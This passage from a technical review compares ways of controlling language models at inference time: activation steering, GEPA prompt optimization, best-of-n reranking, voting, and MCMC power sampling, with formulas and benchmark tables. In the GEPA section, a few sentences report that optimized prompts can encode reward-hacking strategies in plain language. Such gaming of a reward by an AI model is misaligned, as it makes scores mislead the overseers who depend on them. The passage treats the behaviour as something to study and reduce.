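Steering a single layer can leave a range of strengths α that change the output while keeping it fluent. Eshraghi and colleagues varied α while steering two models away from toxic language and toward fear or sadness. The effect grew with α and then leveled off. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, stayed flat at first and then rose sharply, along with repetition. Past that point, raising α added little effect. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward seven styles of question. Its outputs matched the intended style better as α rose, and for most styles fluency held up until α became large.

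Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapses sooner when steering amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one. They also found that common tests can miss the collapse. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 0.5% for every persona except the one that makes up facts, even at strengths that had already made the model's prose incoherent. This is probably because multiple-choice answers are short and give errors little room to accumulate. Perplexity did not track coherence reliably either.

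Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty and compassion, and found that adding the same vector to every token lowered MMLU scores, even at strengths they had chosen for good coherence. It seems safest to conclude that no single benchmark is enough to validate a steering strength, and that developers need to check long answers.

Some fixes keep the activations closer to normal. Eshraghi and colleagues rescale each steered activation to its original length, limit how far it can move along the steering direction, and penalize repeated words. Together, these changes cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 in one test and repetition to about a third. But the penalty acts directly on the words, so the test does not show how much of the gain comes from keeping activations closer to normal.

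Another fix is to steer fewer tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues randomly decide at each token whether to add the vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity, while steering emotions required about 70% of tokens to keep three quarters of the effect. Herbster and colleagues train a classifier on honest and dishonest activations, and steer a token only if its activation falls on the dishonest side of the boundary. In their most reliable version, the correction is proportional to the activation's distance from the boundary. This version raised honesty about as well as uniform steering, preserved general ability better, and produced less repetition over long conversations.

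### AxBench and its successors

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested steering on a few traits at a time, which made methods hard to compare. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, *AXBENCH*. For each layer they tested in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had the model follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers.

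A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. A fluent essay about the bridge therefore scores zero if the user asked for a soup recipe. The benchmark tests each steering method at 14 strengths for each concept, selects the best strength on five instructions, and reports the result on five others.

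For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request. Prompting averaged 0.894, ahead of every steering method. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which uses a vector trained on example responses, averaged 0.543. The standard difference of means was among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it averaged only 0.239 at steering. In every steering method, a higher strength made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

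Sparse autoencoders scored lower still, at 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, each with its own direction, and researchers had hoped these features would allow precise control. Part of the problem was the choice of features. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which better-chosen features scored 0.546 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.191 at the same layer in the original test.

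Jørgensen and Hansen chose features with labeled data. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, through the model and looked for features active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball". Steering with these features came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with little compute, but still scored below prompting. Their concepts were simpler than AxBench's, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the originals, so some of the improvement comes from an easier test. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

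Two other 2026 methods did perform as well as prompting. Bao and colleagues train the vector and its strength, α, together on responses that contain the concept, so they don't have to search for α afterwards. They add the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the user's prompt. They add nothing while the model generates its answer, but the steering still affects the answer because the model attends to the prompt's altered activations.

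Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from the observation that an instruction in the prompt also works by changing activations. They measured the change by running the same response through the model with and without the instruction and subtracting. A prompt turned out to change the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. Their method computes a separate strength for each token:

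strength = α × max(0, h·w + b)

Training sets the vector v, weights w and offset b so that the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible in every layer.

The table compares the scores. Each column has its own set of concepts, which is why prompting has two scores for the smallest model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32 |
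|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Difference of means (2025) | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (2025) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | – |
| Trained vector on four prompt tokens (2026) | 0.803 | – | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Imitation of prompting, all layers (2026) | – | 0.871 | 1.120 | – |

Steering now matches or beats this prompting baseline in most columns, but its leads on the larger models are small. On the 2B model, Heyman and Vandeputte's gain also came with a noticeable drop in relevance. The newer steering methods have an advantage in this comparison because they learn from 72 example responses per concept, while the prompt is a first draft that nobody tested or revised.

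Heyman and Vandeputte also compared methods at equal coherence, which is more informative than a single combined score. They steered models toward three bad traits, adjusting α until the text was as coherent as prompted text, then scored the trait's strength from 0 to 100. On Llama 3.1 8B, difference of means scored 30, while their method and prompting both scored 96. On Qwen2.5 7B, difference of means scored 35, their method 84 and prompting 72. Much of steering's poor reputation therefore comes from difference of means, its crudest version.

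Exact instructions are harder to convey by steering. A single vector for "has sections", for example, cannot specify how many sections. Gemma 2 9B met formatting requirements of this kind 86% of the time with a prompt, at most 72% with steering alone, and 93% with both.

Even the better methods can make a model worse at solving math problems, an effect that AxBench does not measure. Bao and colleagues tested whether steered models could solve problems from a small version of GSM8K while including an unrelated concept in their answers. Gemma 2 9B solved 93% of the problems normally and 89% when prompted to include the concept. Steering every token lowered its accuracy to between 4% and 9%, and steering four prompt tokens lowered it to about 67%.

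### How GEPA optimizes a prompt

Prompt optimization replaces an initial prompt with one that has done well over many rounds of testing. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced a widely used method, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), in their paper *GEPA*. It needs a set of tasks, a way to score answers, and two language models, whose weights stay fixed. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, call the models the executor, which does the tasks, and the optimizer, which rewrites the executor's instructions.

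GEPA sets aside some of the tasks for validation and starts a pool of prompts containing a single simple one. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool.
2. The executor attempts a small batch of tasks with that prompt. Each attempt, with its score, is a rollout.
3. The optimizer reads the prompt and the rollouts, along with any written feedback, such as error messages from a program that failed to run. It works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
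4. The executor attempts the same batch again with the revision. If the average score has not improved, GEPA discards the revision.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the revision on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Suppose the task is to read invoices, and the first prompt is "State the total on this invoice." In the rollouts, the executor sometimes gives the amount before tax and sometimes ignores a deposit. The optimizer might write, "State the amount still owed. Include tax, and subtract any deposit already paid. Give only the number." If the executor gets more of the same invoices right with the new prompt, that prompt moves on to validation.

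The written feedback matters because a score alone carries little information. Given only a score of 0, a reinforcement learning method has to find what to change by trial and error, while the optimizer has written feedback that the answer left out the tax.

Step 1 uses a rule called Pareto sampling. Always revising the prompt with the best average could trap the search, because every new prompt would be a variation on the same idea. GEPA instead looks for prompts that are best at something. Suppose three prompts have these validation scores:

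| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.77 |

Prompt A has the top score on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A for revision two thirds of the time and B one third. It never picks C, which doesn't have the top score on any task, although it would return C if the search ended now. Because GEPA sometimes picks B, later revisions can still build on B's solution to task 3. GEPA can also merge two prompts from the pool, and in a system with several prompts it revises them in turn.

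Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including mathematics and answering questions that need several searches, with Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights, by 6% on average and up to 20%, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the rollouts. Across both models, its total gain was 13%, against 5.6% for MIPROv2, the leading earlier prompt optimizer.

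The prompts it finds can be long. One began as a single line asking for a search query and grew to about a page. It tells the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first result describes a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region. The general lesson is useful, but the example comes from the training tasks, and such details may not help on different tasks.

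### A dial and a text

A developer can adjust the strength of a steering vector, α, raising it a little for slightly more warmth or making it negative for less. Prompts have no equivalent setting, so a developer who changes "be warmer" to "be somewhat warmer" has to test both to find out how much the model's output differs.

A prompt works on almost any model. Steering requires access to the network's activations, which Herbster and colleagues note rules out closed models available only through an API. The prompt optimizer GEPA needs only the model's answers, so Agrawal and colleagues could use it on GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights OpenAI has not released.

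People can also read a prompt, whereas a steering vector is a few thousand numbers whose effect they can learn only by trying it. Biddulph and Carroll found that GEPA's prompts usually describe in plain language the strategy they produce, even when that strategy is reward hacking. Some prompts also contain distracting or useless instructions, so the researchers developed a way to shorten them.

A user can override a prompt more easily than a steering vector. When Bao and colleagues added requests to leave the concept out, the requests overrode prompting more readily than they overrode any kind of steering. This may or may not be an advantage, depending on who is steering the model and who is objecting.

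For both methods, the KL divergence from the base model is not known in advance. When the steering strength α is small, the divergence grows roughly with α², but the coefficient depends on the model, the layer, the vector and the user's request. The approximation fails at the strengths where text starts to break down. A developer can measure the divergence afterwards by sampling texts from the altered model and averaging ln(q(y)/p(y)), provided token probabilities are available for both versions. Many commercial models do not provide them, so the user of a prompt may be unable to measure the divergence.

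The size of a prompt edit doesn't indicate how large its effect will be, either. If a model would answer an English question in French once in a million times, adding "Answer in French" shifts its output distribution by at least 13.8 nats. Rewording a whole paragraph might barely shift it. In Herbster and colleagues' honesty tests, the honest and dishonest system prompts were identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. That difference alone produced two clearly separate groups of activations.

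Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the parts of GEPA's prompts that described unwanted behavior, and the behavior became less common without retraining. GEPA itself accepts a revision that raises the batch score even slightly, however much the new wording changes the model's other behavior, because it has no term for the size of that change.

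## Best-of-n and reranking

In best-of-n, the number of samples alone limits how far the model's outputs can shift and how often the selected output beats an ordinary one. With a steering vector or a new prompt, nobody can tell in advance how far the outputs will shift.

### What best-of-n returns

Best-of-n draws n outputs independently from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Developers often call this reranking because the scorer reorders the model's candidates. The scorer can be a trained reward model, a set of software tests or anything else that ranks outputs. Only the ranking matters, so doubling every score does not change which output is returned.

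This makes the resulting distribution easy to derive. Give every output a rank u, the share of the base model's outputs that score below it. The worst output has rank 0 and the best has a rank close to 1. A single draw from the base model is equally likely to land anywhere in between. The winner of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

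n u^(n−1)

Its mean is n/(n+1), so with n = 4 the winner outranks 80% of the base model's outputs on average.

The derivation treats every output as too rare to draw twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact formula for a finite set of outputs with different scores. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability

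F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

In Wahi's toy model with five outputs, output c has F = 0.96 and F⁻ = 0.80. Best-of-2 therefore returns c with probability 0.96² − 0.80², or 28%.

The mean rank is also a win rate, the probability that the chosen output beats a fresh draw from the base model according to the same reward. If we draw n + 1 outputs and apply best-of-n to the first n, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the chosen output beats the last one with probability n/(n+1). Ties count as half a win and lower the rate, which is why Beirami and colleagues state n/(n+1) as an upper bound.

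### How far it moves from the base model

The base model's ranks have a density of 1 everywhere, so the KL divergence is the average of ln(n u^(n−1)) over the winners. The average of ln u for the winner of n draws is −1/n, which gives

ln n − (n−1)/n

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) takes the same approach and adds the condition that no single score has positive probability. For years, many papers stated the formula as exact without this condition. Beirami and colleagues proved that without it, the formula is generally only an upper bound.

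Their counterexample is a model that flips a coin, with heads scoring 1 and tails 0. Best-of-n returns tails only when all n flips are tails, so for large n it almost always returns heads. As n grows, the divergence from the original model approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it. At n = 64 the formula gives 3.17. This is too high because the formula treats every extra sample as a chance to find something better, but after the first heads, no flip can score higher.

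If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For a paragraph of free text, even the most likely version might have a probability of one in a million, which would keep the error at n = 64 below 0.01 nats. The error is larger for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was already noticeably too high at around 20 samples. Because the formula overstates the divergence, papers that plotted reward against it made best-of-n look slightly worse than it was.

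Tied scores have the same effect as repeated outputs. If a tenth of a model's programs pass every test and so tie for the top score, best-of-n can at best return a random passing program, which corresponds to a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the model's own distribution.

The table gives both bounds. Its last two columns describe the tilted distribution with the same mean rank, when the rank itself is the reward.

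| n | KL bound for best-of-n (nats) | Highest possible win rate | λ of the matching tilt | KL of the matching tilt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 2.15 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 4.80 | 0.617 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% | 17.0 | 1.833 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 98.5% | 65.0 | 3.174 |
| 1024 | 5.932 | 99.9% | 1025 | 5.932 |

Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 16 raises the win rate by 14 points and the KL divergence from the base model by 1.2 nats, while increasing it from 64 to 1024 raises the win rate by less than 1.5 points and the divergence by 2.8 nats.

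### Nearly the best trade, by its own score

The tilt reaches a given mean rank with the least divergence of any distribution, so the last column shows the minimum divergence possible. Best-of-n almost matches this minimum. Its excess peaks at about 0.023 nats, for n = 3, and is practically zero by n = 16.

The two are so close because best-of-n is itself a tilt whose reward is the logarithm of the rank, since u^(n−1) = exp((n−1) ln u). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that for a single continuous output, best-of-n matches a tilt exactly only if the reward is ln u, up to a scale and a shift. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) calls best-of-n Pareto-optimal, meaning that no method wins more often at the same divergence. The table shows this holds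 to within a few hundredths of a nat.

Not every selection method trades divergence for win rate as well as best-of-n does. Beirami and colleagues analyze a filter that keeps drawing until an output's score reaches a threshold. To win 80% of the time, the filter has to accept only the top 40% of outputs. That takes 2.5 draws on average, compared with 4 for best-of-n, but the divergence is 0.92 nats instead of 0.64. Anyone who cares more about compute than about divergence might reasonably prefer the filter.

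Best-of-n's near-optimality also depends on measuring success by rank. An example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has three possible outputs with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 reaches an average reward of 0.24 at a divergence of 0.42 nats, while a tilt on the raw reward reaches the same average at 0.21 nats. The third output's reward is five times the second's, but best-of-n uses only their order, so much of its divergence comes from promoting the second output. When the size of the reward matters, as it does with money or lives, best-of-n can diverge more than necessary for the average reward it achieves.

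Under some conditions, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilt shrinks to zero as the text grows, even with raw rewards. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this for texts whose tokens are independent of one another, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to texts in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Both results assume that the reward is a sum of local rewards, and both require n to grow exponentially with length. If the allowed divergence from the original model is 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token text needs about 22,000 samples and a 200-token text needs nearly 500 million, so these theorems have little bearing on best-of-16. A numerical experiment in the 2024 paper is more relevant. With randomly generated distributions over more than a thousand outputs, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt stayed below 0.01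 nats for every n up to 1000. With fewer than ten outputs, the experiment showed only that it stayed below 0.5 nats.

All of this concerns the proxy reward. A win rate of 94% means that the scorer rates the chosen output higher 94% of the time, and a scorer that rewards length would give the same 94% for picking the longest of 16 answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the true performance of best-of-n depends on the quality of the proxy.

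Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n can achieve the best win rate under the true reward that any method could guarantee from samples and scores alone. This holds if the base model gives enough probability to good outputs and the proxy rarely disagrees with the true reward about which of two base-model outputs is better. It also requires a well-chosen n, since too many samples can make the true result worse. Earlier theory had found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured success by the average true reward and the proxy's error by squared differences. Sriraman and Block object that rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not which output best-of-n selects. Their measure of error, the rate of pairwise disagreement, is better suited to reward models trained on pairwise comparisons.

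### Softer and smoother versions

Best-of-n has a coarse dial. The smallest step, from one sample to two, already costs up to 0.19 nats, and nothing lies in between.

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n outputs with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the output's score and λ is a second setting alongside n. If four candidates score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, their chances at λ = 2 are 11%, 20%, 24% and 45%. At λ = 10, the best one has a 94% chance. At λ = 0, the choice is uniformly random, which is equivalent to sampling once from the base model. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

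For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence between the tilt and soft best-of-n is at most

sinh²(λ/2) / n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. With 100 samples, the limit is 0.014 nats at λ = 2 and 55 nats at λ = 10, which guarantees nothing. A strong tilt puts most of its probability on the very best outputs, and 100 samples may not include one. The paper also proves that the 1/n rate can't be improved in general. In the example with three outputs, 100 samples at λ = 2.3 would come within about 0.02 nats of the cheaper tilt, for 25 times as many samples as best-of-4.

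Soft best-of-n depends on the scale of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their ranking. Because the scores are multiplied by λ inside an exponential, making them ten times larger has the same effect as making λ ten times larger. A λ that suits one reward model may be far too strong for another, or for the same reward model on a prompt where its scores vary more.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a different way to smooth the dial, called Best-of-Poisson. It chooses the number of samples at random, as one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and then runs ordinary best-of-n. To find the distribution of the winner's rank, average n u^(n−1) over the possible values of n. The result is

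(μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1))

which already contains the exponential of a tilt. Since μ can take any positive value, the method covers every strength from the base model upwards with a single setting. For the same mean rank, its divergence exceeds that of the tilt by at most 0.007 nats.

Best-of-Poisson improves only slightly on best-of-n. To match best-of-4's mean rank of 0.8, it needs μ of about 3.67, so it draws 4.67 samples on average. Those extra two-thirds of a sample reduce the KL divergence from the base model by 0.019 nats. The method's accuracy also applies to a tilt on ranks rather than raw scores, because Khalaf and colleagues assume that base-model scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is true of ranks by definition but seldom of raw scores. A developer who wants a tilt on the raw reward still needs something like soft best-of-n.

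### Voting

When many samples end in the same short answer, their agreement can replace the scorer. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, has the model solve a problem several times, groups the solutions by final answer and returns the most common one. It needs no reward model, but a program must be able to compare the answers. It therefore works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for poems or pictures, since no two samples are the same.

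Suppose the base model gives these answers to a math problem. The other 24% of its samples are rare wrong answers with low scores.

| Answer | Share of samples | Proxy reward | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 45% | 0.50 | no |
| 36 | 30% | 0.80 | yes |
| 7 | 1% | 0.95 | no |

With enough samples, a majority vote settles on 24. In general the vote converges to whichever answer the base model gives most often, adding up all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove that accuracy on a set of problems therefore approaches a fixed limit, the share of problems on which the most probable answer is correct. It gets there exponentially fast, at a speed that depends on the lead of the top answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for this: with A possible answers and a lead of γ, a vote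 over K samples misses the top answer with probability at most

(A − 1) exp(−Kγ²/2)

If a model has ten possible answers and its most likely answer leads the next by 30 percentage points, a vote over 150 samples has less than a 1.1% chance of selecting a different answer. With a 10-point lead, the same guarantee requires nine times as many samples.

On a problem like the one in the table, voting lowers accuracy from 30% with a single sample to zero with a very large vote. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that this happens on every problem whose most common answer is wrong: as samples accumulate, the vote's accuracy falls to zero even though the chance that at least one sample is correct rises to one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measures this loss by comparing a vote over 64 samples with a single sample. Such losses are not rare on hard questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning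 Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites results for two models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in which voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other.

Voting works best when wrong answers differ. Althoubi tested whether explicit reasoning affects how often they match, using two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a reasoning phase on the same weights. In all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made the models correct more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average, and the two effects roughly canceled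 out.

Weighted voting adds up the proxy rewards of the samples that give each answer, instead of counting the samples. In the table, 24 gets 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225 and 36, the correct answer, wins with 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. Wu and colleagues argue informally that weighting raises the limit on accuracy whenever the reward model scores correct solutions higher on average. In their math experiments, weighted voting consistently beat unweighted voting.

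Weighted voting helps only if the weights indicate which answers are correct. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by measures of the model's confidence, such as the probability it gave to its answer. None of the 280 combinations of eight models, five benchmarks and seven weighting methods beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of tests. The weights changed the outcome in only 1.5% of cases, and were right in 56% of those.

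A reward-weighted vote can choose the wrong answer even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose the correct answer scores 1 but appears in only 10% of samples, while a half-right answer scores 0.5 and appears in 25%. The half-right answer wins the vote, 0.125 to 0.10, although best-of-n would have picked the correct one. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) use cases like this to prove that neither plain nor weighted voting is reliable in the worst case, however many samples one draws.

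The paper's own method, Best-of-Majority, combines the vote with the reward. It groups the samples by answer, discards every answer whose share falls below a threshold α, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. In the table, best-of-n with 500 samples would almost certainly return 7. With α = 2%, Best-of-Majority discards 7 and returns 36. The reasoning is that a reward model was trained on few examples of answers that the base model rarely gives, so its high scores for them deserve little trust.

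Di and colleagues tested this on MATH-500 with 500 samples per problem from Qwen3 4B and a separate 7B reward model. Best-of-n got 83.6% right, majority voting 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α. Best-of-Majority clearly beat best-of-n, but it beat majority voting by at most five problems out of 500, using the α that scored best on the test itself. The method was also designed for settings where the user may submit several answers and needs only one to be right, but with ten submissions allowed, all three methods scored about 90%.

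Best-of-Majority needs both a scorer and answers that can be compared with each other, and it fails when the correct answer's frequency is below the threshold α. In theory, α should be three-quarters of the base model's probability of giving the correct answer, but that probability isn't known in advance.

### The limit of the sample

Selection can return only outputs the base model has drawn, so the number of samples limits how much selection can favor any output. The chance of drawing an output at least once in n attempts is at most n times its probability, so no method of choosing among n samples can make it more than n times as likely. It follows that the KL divergence of any such method from the base model is at most ln n, while a change of prompt is subject to neither limit.

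Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition math problems to three open reasoning models and drew 16 responses to each. Majority voting was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 responses was right 87.7% of the time, so a perfect selector would have gained about nine points over voting. When the vote was wrong, the responses included the correct answer in only 43% of cases, and no selector could have corrected the rest.

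To correct the rest, a method has to produce new answers. Ma and Zhang drew eight further responses from the same model and replaced the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer, which rarely happened. Having the model write eight programs and running them worked better. When at least six had to agree, the programs corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Responses from a more accurate model corrected up to nine per 100. But when that model's responses were used to correct the weakest of the three models, a vote over those eight responses alone scored higher than the combination, so generating the weaker model's 16 samples wasted compute.

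## Sampling from a chosen target with MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo

Best-of-n can only keep or discard whole answers, so discarding an answer that goes wrong halfway also discards its good first half. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can keep the good half and try other endings. A developer chooses a target distribution in advance, and the distribution of samples from either method gets closer to it with more computation.

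### Metropolis–Hastings on text

Sampling from the tilted distribution is hard because Z is a sum over all possible outputs. But Z cancels when we divide one output's probability by another's, so we can compare two outputs without computing it. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard form of MCMC, relies only on such comparisons.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, apply it to language models. The model first writes an answer x. The sampler picks a random position in x, keeps the text before it, and has the model write a new ending, which gives a second answer x′. It then replaces x with x′ with probability

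min(1, [π(x′)/π(x)] × [q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)])

and otherwise keeps x. This repeats many times. Here π is the target distribution, and q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current answer is x. The second ratio corrects for the model writing some endings more often than others.

Suppose the target is the tilted distribution and the base model writes the endings. For answers of equal length, the base probabilities in the two ratios cancel, which leaves

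min(1, exp(λ[r(x′) − r(x)]))

With λ = 2, a new ending that lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0.5 has a 55% chance of acceptance, since exp(−0.6) = 0.55. The sampler always accepts an ending that raises the reward. Accepting some worse answers keeps it from getting stuck on the first decent one. Given enough steps, the acceptance formula makes each answer appear as often as its probability under the target.

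This guarantee requires little more than a sampler that can get from any answer to any other, which this one can do because the cut may fall at the first token. It doesn't bound the number of steps needed. Karan and Du note that this number can grow exponentially when the starting answer or the proposals are poor, and that long texts make this worse.

### The power distribution

Karan and Du use no external reward. Their target is the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each whole text to a power α above 1 and rescales:

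p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

At α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Since p^α equals p × exp((α − 1) ln p), this is a tilted distribution whose reward is the model's own log-probability, with λ = α − 1. The method assumes that more probable solutions are more often correct, and when that is false, it makes the model's errors more probable.

The power distribution differs from sampling at temperature T = 1/α, although both raise probabilities to the power α. Low temperature rescales the probabilities at every token, while the power distribution rescales them once, over whole texts. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a toy model that adds 2 and 2. The model first chooses to plan (40%) or to guess (60%), then answers "4" 95% of the time after planning and 55% of the time after guessing. The table compares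 the results for α = 4.

| Text | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then "4" | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, then "5" | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess, then "4" | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess, then "5" | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| Total correct | 71% | 74% | 86% |

Low temperature sharpens the 60/40 split at the first choice, raising the probability of guessing to 84%. But guessing splits its probability between two answers, and the most probable text is the one that plans and answers "4".

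Ji and colleagues prove that the two distributions differ by one factor per token, which they call ζ. It is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations after that token, each raised to the power α. In the example, ζ is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.815 after planning and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.133 after guessing. Planning therefore gets a weight of 0.4⁴ × 0.815 = 0.0209 and guessing gets 0.6⁴ × 0.133 = 0.0172, which gives planning a probability of 55%.

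Metropolis–Hastings reaches the same result without computing ζ. Suppose the current text is "guess, then 4", the cut falls at the start, and the model proposes "plan, then 4" at temperature 0.25. The target ratio (0.55/0.31) times the proposal ratio (0.58/0.16) is about 6, so the sampler accepts. It accepts the reverse move only about one time in six, which compensates for the model proposing "guess" far more often than "plan".

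### Against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du set α to 4. They grow the text in blocks of 192 tokens and run ten Metropolis–Hastings steps after each block. Each step cuts the text anywhere in what has been written so far, and the base model writes a new ending at temperature 0.25. Because the text grows gradually, each round starts from a beginning that already roughly fits the target.

They compared this with models trained on MATH problems using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GPQA-Diamond.

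| Model | Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base model | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
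| Phi-3.5 mini | Base model | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the GRPO models had not been trained on. It also beat GRPO on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to everyday requests. However, much of the improvement comes from lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation. For Qwen2.5-Math, this accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH-500. The Phi comparison shows little about power sampling, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

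Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the same sampler with the same settings on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. It improved MATH-500 accuracy by 2.35 to 3.50 points, and their own GRPO-trained models scored about 10 points higher still. Their baseline was temperature 0.6, which partly explains why the sampler's gain is so much smaller than the 25 points above.

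Power sampling mostly improved reliability. Over eight runs on MATH-500 with Qwen3 4B, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved two problems that ordinary sampling never did, and missed ten that ordinary sampling solved.

They also tested the two Qwen models on AIME, a much harder competition with 30 problems a year.

| Model and year | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | GRPO |
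|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
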